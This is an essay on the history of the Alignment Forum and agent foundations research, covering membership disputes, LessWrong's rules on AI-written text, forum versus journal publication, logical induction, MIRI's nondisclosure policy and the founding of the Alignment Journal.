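The forecast for posts may have been even closer than this suggests. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's writing that covered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, found that output grew to over 400 articles a year, or just over one a day. The team's total of 2,000 therefore probably included older posts copied from IAFF and LessWrong. The number of comments, however, was almost three times the forecast.

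### A smaller share of a larger site

Agent foundations was prominent on the new forum from the start. Around the launch, the team released three introductory sequences, at about a post a day. *Embedded Agency* presented MIRI's approach to all of LessWrong's readers. Rohin Shah's *Value Learning* covered how a system could learn what people want, and Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* covered training AI systems by having people solve hard problems with the help of earlier versions.

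In 2022 theoretical work still tended to appear on the forum, while applied work more often appeared as preprints. *Researching Alignment Research* sorted the field's writing into groups by computer. The largest group, "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, and the paper also identified it as the field's historical origin. At most 46% of the 2,138 forum posts belonged to this group. Agent foundations, MIRI's subject, must have had a smaller share, because the "alignment foundations" label is broader.

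During 2021 no main topic accounted for more than 30% of posts on LessWrong, but from April 2022 posts about AI rose sharply while other topics stayed about level. *From Paperclips to Bombs* found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, discussion of AI on LessWrong moved from abstract dangers towards ones that people could already observe. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks rather than splitting into camps. The paper measured discussion of risk, not mathematics, but it suggests that agent foundations lost ground partly because existing members' interests changed, and not only because newcomers outnumbered them.

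Agent foundations is also a small part of AI safety by staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical workers in the field in 2025. It lists MIRI's agent foundations team as having 10 and closing in 2024. Even if that team had survived, it would have been less than 2% of the field. Independent researchers and small groups such as Dovetail also work on agent foundations, but they add far too few people to match the growth in machine learning work.

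Linda Linsefors's posts illustrate the change. In 2018 she was one of the summer fellows who filled the beta with posts. Around 1 September 2025, the newest item in the Alignment Forum's comment feed was her note on neural networks that represent more concepts than they have neurons. It estimated the error that different ways of storing the concepts would produce. The next item, two days older, was from a discussion comparing decision theories. The site still included MIRI's old problems, along with questions that IAFF's rules would have discouraged.

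The forum's recommended reading for newcomers puts *Embedded Agency* first, which made agent foundations more prominent than its size warranted. A reader who found the list in late 2021 "took it quite seriously/literally" and read the illustrated version before any other alignment research. They later came to appreciate it, but found it a confusing introduction to alignment. Someone else pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A member of the forum's team agreed and offered to use any replacement paragraph a reader sent in.

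### Complaints about getting in

The first complaint about membership was that nobody outside the team knew the standard. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a LessWrong user noted that applicants could submit papers, posts or comments but had little idea what would count as good enough. A moderator replied that the forum had been in a transition period when nobody was actively attending to promoting posts or adding members. The moderator expected to start doing this soon, by reading people's comments and asking whether they would reliably promote content like that.

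Another user who had just got in asked why, and learned that the moderator had gone through old applications before a writing day and approved three or four people. The moderator said people usually got in through good comments on LessWrong, alignment work the moderators already knew and liked, or attendance at certain events. The last two favored people connected to the existing groups.

In 2021, a doctoral student in interpretability wrote a longer complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student and Owen Shen, who was already a member, had spent about eight months on a review of the field that summarized 70 papers. The student applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more before the review came out in April, but never heard back. After Shen contacted a moderator he knew, the student finally learned that people became members mainly by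 posting on LessWrong.

When Shen published the review on the forum, the student who co-wrote it could not answer comments, and Shen had to fix the typos and handle the replies. A moderator declined to make the student a member, then explained that nobody was responsible for such decisions. The moderator offered to ask the rest of the team, but soon wrote that they were too busy to look into it for a few weeks and suggested trying another moderator.

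The student thought this kept out useful contributors and would make academics take AI safety less seriously. LessWrong also seemed a strange gateway, because people interested in AI safety may not care about rationality, and the link might one day make AI safety partisan. The student found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the forum.

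The leader of the LessWrong team apologized in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, and called the co-author problem a bug that he would fix. He said the team used the application form only to collect information for the next round of invitations, and had warned on the form that it accepted very few people. Members could promote anyone's work, so he saw them more as curators than authors. Most people with posts on the forum were not members.

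He gave several reasons for keeping the forum closed. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open one. Explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff, and trial memberships would leave people angry when they ended. Earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to attract enough regular users, and he thought this one would have failed too without LessWrong.

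The team leader's case for restricting membership is fairly strong, but it did not excuse the confusion. As another reader pointed out, visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box, but after creating an account they learned that they needed an administrator's approval. They saw no notice that they could comment on LessWrong. Even a regular user of the forum hadn't known that members promoted comments from LessWrong. A few members did almost all the promoting, so a good post might wait a long time if it didn't interest them.

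The team leader said that the team had considered the student's case and wanted more highly relevant papers or very good references. He added that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. Researchers could publish it in computer science venues much more easily than work resembling agent foundations, so the moderators did not see a lot of it. Agent foundations researchers had started their own forum partly because journals did not suit their work. Six years later, the moderators of its successor knew that kind of work best, and people in interpretability, a more conventional subject, were having trouble getting in.

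Because of the complaint, non-members could submit posts directly to the forum from August 2021. The team promised a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection, as the student had suggested. Submitted posts appeared on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision. This dealt with the team leader's main objection to a queue, that authors would get no response while they waited.

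The team kept its standard for membership and told people who worked professionally on alignment that they might not qualify, "even if you are doing really great work".

### The forum in 2025 and 2026

*How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the forum's guide, still had the 2021 rules in November 2026. The guide still listed *Embedded Agency* first on its reading list and gave the number of members as 50 to 100, which was the team's 2018 estimate of everyone working in the field. If that membership figure is still right, and all the members are among the 620 technical workers counted in 2025, they make up between 8% and 16% of the field.

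The team has had doubts about the forum's future. In 2023 LessWrong began raising its standards for new users because of a wave of newcomers interested in AI. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compares the site to a university, which has a place for both students and professors but does not admit everyone. The change also affected the forum, since outsiders usually reached it through LessWrong. One commenter thought it odd to expect people to have read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality before they could post about interpretability on the Alignment Forum. Another complained of not being allowed to post on the forum, and said that decent posts about AI got lost on LessWrong.

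A member of the LessWrong team answered that the forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that it was created when almost everyone in the field had read those essays. This seems inconsistent with the launch announcement, which described "a single online hub" for all ideas in the field. The team member wished that alignment researchers had another forum, and mentioned renaming this one, starting a broader one, or closing it and letting others replace it. The site was still running under the same name in late 2026.

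The forum's current activity is harder to judge. In the comment feed from around 1 September 2025, the second most recent comment was two days old, whereas the forum had about nine comments a day in its first three years. But 1 September was a public holiday in the United States, and a single snapshot is weak evidence. The forum still matters enough that the 2025 edition of an annual review of technical AI safety covered every post on it.

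The newest rules concern text written by AI. Every forum post also appears on LessWrong, so in practice LessWrong's rules apply to the forum too. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from using any text generated by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they vouched for the result and spent at least one minute on every 50 words.

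An AI agent could contribute only if a human put substantial thought into the post and vouched for it. Under the policy's one exception, which is still in force, an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

LessWrong updated its LLM policy in March 2026. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team explained that it had enforced the old policy fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else. Writers must now put AI-generated text in marked blocks that name the model. A detector checks posts from new and established users, and any that score too high are automatically rejected. The team argued that readers want to know what the author believes, and that authors who let a model write for them may be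 unable to defend their own sentences.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected because he feared he would have to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up in his style and then edits the result. The team replied that light editing was allowed and that his posts looked fine, and one member reported that the detector had scored them at zero. When Nanda asked why the site could not trust authors to stand by their work, the team answered that even some highly rated users misjudged how much of a text was their own.

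The rules allow mathematics done with AI. Arguments and examples that someone developed with a model's help don't count as AI text if the person writes them up. Code is also exempt, which presumably includes proofs written for a computer to check.

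## Forum posts as the main form of publication

On IAFF and later on the Alignment Forum, agent foundations researchers usually posted a result as soon as they could explain it. They relied on readers to point out mistakes in the comments, and they wrote a paper later or not at all. This let a very small field move quickly, but much of its work was never formally reviewed and counted for little in an academic career. Funders, conference organisers and the founders of a new journal have since tried to provide that review. MIRI, however, stopped sharing most of its new results in 2018.

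### Why researchers posted early

When the LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum, it said that two decades earlier it might have started a conference or a journal instead. It chose a forum because it expected online review to be faster and more thorough. Members could post anything they would bring up with a colleague in the lab or with someone at a workshop.

Garrabrant's 2015 posts about the Benford test are typical. He described the test, then posted a failed attempt to pass it, warning readers that he would prove nothing about the attempt. Another IAFF post, *Benford Test with Gaps*, makes the test harder by adding sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. It gives no algorithm that passes, because its author knew of none, but it proves that a similar, stronger requirement is impossible to meet. A journal would probably have rejected both posts, though anyone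 working on the problem would have wanted to read them.

The comments served as the review. The original post used numbers of the form n ↑ⁿ n, and a reader doubted that the test made sense because an even n always gives an even number. Garrabrant replied that the test concerns the first digit, which has little to do with whether a number is even. The real exceptions are powers of 10, because if n is a power of 10, so is n ↑ⁿ n, and it must start with a 1. The reader then withdrew the objection.

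MIRI released the paper on the Benford test that September and took the background for its announcement from one of the posts. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2016, when forum readers had been following the problem for about a year.

Soares gave another reason to prefer posts. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated, so they make unimpressive papers. He apologised that his academic papers poorly explained what had confused him.

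Posting was also open to people without a degree or a university job, although members decided whose work got onto the forums.

### What the habit cost

The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026, made the fullest case against relying on forums. They argued that feedback there is very uneven and hard for outsiders to interpret, and that only the most popular posts get a close reading from experts. Universities treat such reviewing as informal, so the experts get little credit for it. The lack of close reading is a particular problem for mathematics, where a proof can look convincing but fail at one step that nobody checked.

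Forum publication also puts authors at a disadvantage, since a graduate student who spends a year writing excellent posts has no formal publications to show a hiring committee. Posts can be hard to find as well, as they were for people looking for the troll bridge problem.

Submitting to an existing venue was often no better. The journal's first announcement describes a gap between blog posts and machine learning conferences. Some work needs a stricter check than a post gets but has little chance at a conference because, for example, it does not improve a score on a standard benchmark.

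### Logical induction, from posts to paper

Logical induction went through nearly every stage, from rough posts to a long paper. The dates below come mostly from Garrabrant's own recollections.

| Date | Result | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | An algorithm that passes the Benford test | IAFF, then a paper that September |
| July 2015 | "Inductive coherence", a stricter standard for keeping probabilities consistent; Fallenstein finds a method that meets it a couple of months later | A paper in April 2016 |
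| November 2015 | A cleaner algorithm for the Benford test | The Berkeley seminar |
| February 2016 | One rule that covers both requirements | MIRI's office |
| September 2016 | The full theory | A paper of more than 120 pages |

Partial results appeared on the forum, but the breakthrough did not. Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor proved its central claim the day he had the idea. The group then spent about six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time was unsure whether to publish. In its review of 2015, MIRI said only that it had made some "soon-to-be-announced" progress.

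*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows why ordinary probability theory cannot handle uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner has not yet calculated. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic any statement implies a true one. In probability theory, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

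Their alternative is the betting market described above, in which each claim is a share that pays $1 if it is true and the reasoner's probability is the share's price. A slow theorem-proving process settles which shares pay. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits, a trader can sell one share each time, collecting 15 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader gains an average of 5 cents a share, and the total grows without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no fast trading program can exploit for unlimited gains without risking unlimited losses, so it must eventually price such shares at about 10 cents.

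A commenter on a mathematics blog briefly explained how the algorithm achieves this. The algorithm simulates all the fast traders and combines them into one large trader, which the paper calls a trading firm. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm cannot gain. For this to work, the traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys one share at 60 cents or below and sells one at any higher price always wants to trade. If the trader instead buys less and less as the price nears 60 cents, and only then starts to sell, there is a price at which they do nothing. A fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for the whole market at once. If the firm cannot make unlimited profits, neither can any trader inside it.

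Writing a paper also made the group connect its work to older research, which a forum post does not have to do. Garrabrant and colleagues traced the idea that probabilities should follow observed patterns to Leonard Savage in 1967, and several of their other requirements to I. J. Good in 1950. They also acknowledged that their algorithm wastes computing power, cannot decide which questions to think about, and may take an extremely long time to behave well. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

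Within days, Yuan (2016) explained the result in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the n-Category Café, a blog popular with category theorists. Yuan hoped the result would get more attention from mathematicians. David Corfield, a philosopher who had written years earlier about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. He thought mathematicians judge conjectures largely by analogy, and he expected the algorithm to explain little of this.

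Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a fast program can list pairs of claims that are usually both true or both false, the inductor's prices for the paired claims will come to match, except where it can do better by telling them apart. Another mathematician, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies come in such neat pairs, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. This was good peer review in a blog's comments, but it happened only because a mathematician with the right readers had chosen to write about the paper.

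Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) later gave a shorter account in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, whose title uses a term philosophers would recognise. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) called logical induction "Garrabrant induction" and the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. The method has had much less influence on machine learning. Soares wrote in 2018 that researchers there were not using it and were not meant to.

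### Work that stayed in posts

Many results of the same period were never formally published, or were published much later. MIRI's review of 2015 listed as formally unpublished Kosoy's work on optimal estimators, Fallenstein's on "modal universes" (a setting for testing proof-based decision theories), and everything that came out of the proof-length conjecture. Functional decision theory was also unpublished then, but the *Journal of Philosophy* later published a paper defending it.

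Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009 to answer a question of Yudkowsky's, roughly whether a decision theory would choose itself. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Someone who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. An agent that reconsiders after seeing the coin would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from the start, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

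Intuitively, the theory approves of itself, and this is its main claimed advantage. But the first published proofs that it does appeared only in 2025, and they relied on strong assumptions. By then the idea had spread, and people in the field had used and debated it for 16 years. Newcomers had no way to tell which parts researchers had proved and which they only expected to be true.

### MIRI keeps its results private

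In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. In the same update, Salamon recalled that even before this policy, MIRI had anxiously checked that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it.

Soares, who signed the update, was mainly worried about helping people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 comes out as between 1.97 and 2.03. It guards against errors but makes nothing faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory eventually helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI hoped to find deep ideas about how minds pursue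 goals, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict which of the two examples those ideas would resemble.

The policy was also meant to help people think. Researchers had told Soares that they held back from ideas that might be risky to share, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. He also doubted that outsiders were missing much. Most scientists could safely wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism to a few equations, and Soares considered MIRI's current work closer to Faraday's notes.

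Soares's argument for secrecy was an argument against the forums' whole approach of publishing notes. He admitted that secrecy would deprive MIRI of outside feedback and collaborators, and would make it harder for donors and possible recruits to judge the work. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial.

Public work on agent foundations continued, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he posted in 2020 and turned into a paper the next year. But the newer research, for which MIRI was hiring most of its staff, did not appear on the forums. Even some progress on the old agenda became hard to follow. In one update, Soares mentioned in passing that he had solved the original version of the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He did not give the solution, but promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

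Recruits such as Arthur had to judge MIRI mainly by its people. The policy of keeping research private also made it harder for others to learn from failures. Eisenstat's public refutation of the proof-length conjecture showed everyone why the idea did not work, but when MIRI gave up on its new research in 2020, outsiders learned only that it had failed and could not examine the ideas. Soares's fear of spreading dangerous ideas was reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of the private results justified it.

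### Adding review afterwards

Open Philanthropy, a funder, made an early attempt at outside review. While deciding how much to give MIRI, it sent some of MIRI's papers to reviewers and published the results as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the papers, Fallenstein and Kumar's on chains of reasoning systems, had already passed peer review at a conference on theorem provers before one external and two internal reviewers assessed it. The review was careful, but it was done once, to inform a grant, and it covered papers rather than posts.

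In December 2019, LessWrong's users began an annual review of posts at least a year old, a delay that gives them time to see which ideas lasted. They nominate posts, write reviews and vote. In 2021, Adam Shimi and two colleagues tried something closer to a journal's review, writing detailed assessments of a few Alignment Forum posts, including one by Kokotajlo. Both efforts depended on volunteers, and a vote by forum users cannot establish that a proof is correct.

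The organisers of ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference, offered reviewers for its proceedings $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, they offered one reviewer another $100 to write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, so that readers would learn more from the review than that the paper had passed. This cost about $850 a paper. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the summaries, but there were very few.

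One of the papers was Demski's new attempt to prove that updateless decision theory approves of itself. He defined a fair decision problem as, roughly, one in which an agent can be punished only for its pattern of decisions. He proved that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. He also gave conditions under which that trust is justified.

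The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, praised the definition of fairness but warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". Most forum comments are less useful to someone deciding whether to read a paper. Herrmann was not new to the subject, though, as he seems to be the person who was starting a MIRIx group in Irvine in 2019.

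### The Alignment Journal

Some of the same people then founded a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, announced in 2026. It opened to submissions from everyone on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). The journal belongs to Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of ILIAD, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided most of its first year of funding.

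The eight senior editors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Of these, Kosoy's research is closest to agent foundations. The seven advisers include Marcus Hutter, Paul Christiano and Victoria Krakovna, as well as people from outside the field such as Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

According to its statement of scope, the Alignment Journal seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Agent foundations is among the subjects it especially welcomes. It also invites negative results, including counterexamples and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Eisenstat's refutation of the proof-length conjecture would fit that description well.

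Many forum posts would not qualify for the journal, which rejects research agendas and opinion pieces without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Every submission must already be on a recognised preprint site, so a forum post alone is not enough. Authors also cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference.

The plan was to pay reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent report, and add bonuses for finishing early and for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with a summary, would earn $1,500. The founders considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper cost $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Review would therefore add 1.5% to 6% to the cost.

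They also listed problems with paying reviewers. Reviewers might argue over whether their work was excellent, editors might favor friends, and some government employees and foreign students could not accept the money. Unlike LessWrong, the journal planned to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they took responsibility for the result.

Readers of the Alignment Journal's first announcement raised other doubts. One thought the name was wrong because much theoretical safety research does not concern matching an AI's values to people's. This reader, for example, studies which kinds of system would be safe for other reasons. Another wished the founders luck in resisting the incentives that had spoiled academic publishing. The founders acknowledged this danger, warning that a badly run journal could become a bottleneck for people chasing status.

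When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. One is about what happens when an AI pursues an imperfect measure of human values, and it recommends designs such as the quantilizers that Taylor had proposed at MIRI a decade earlier. That paper still had no reviewers, and the page invited readers to volunteer.
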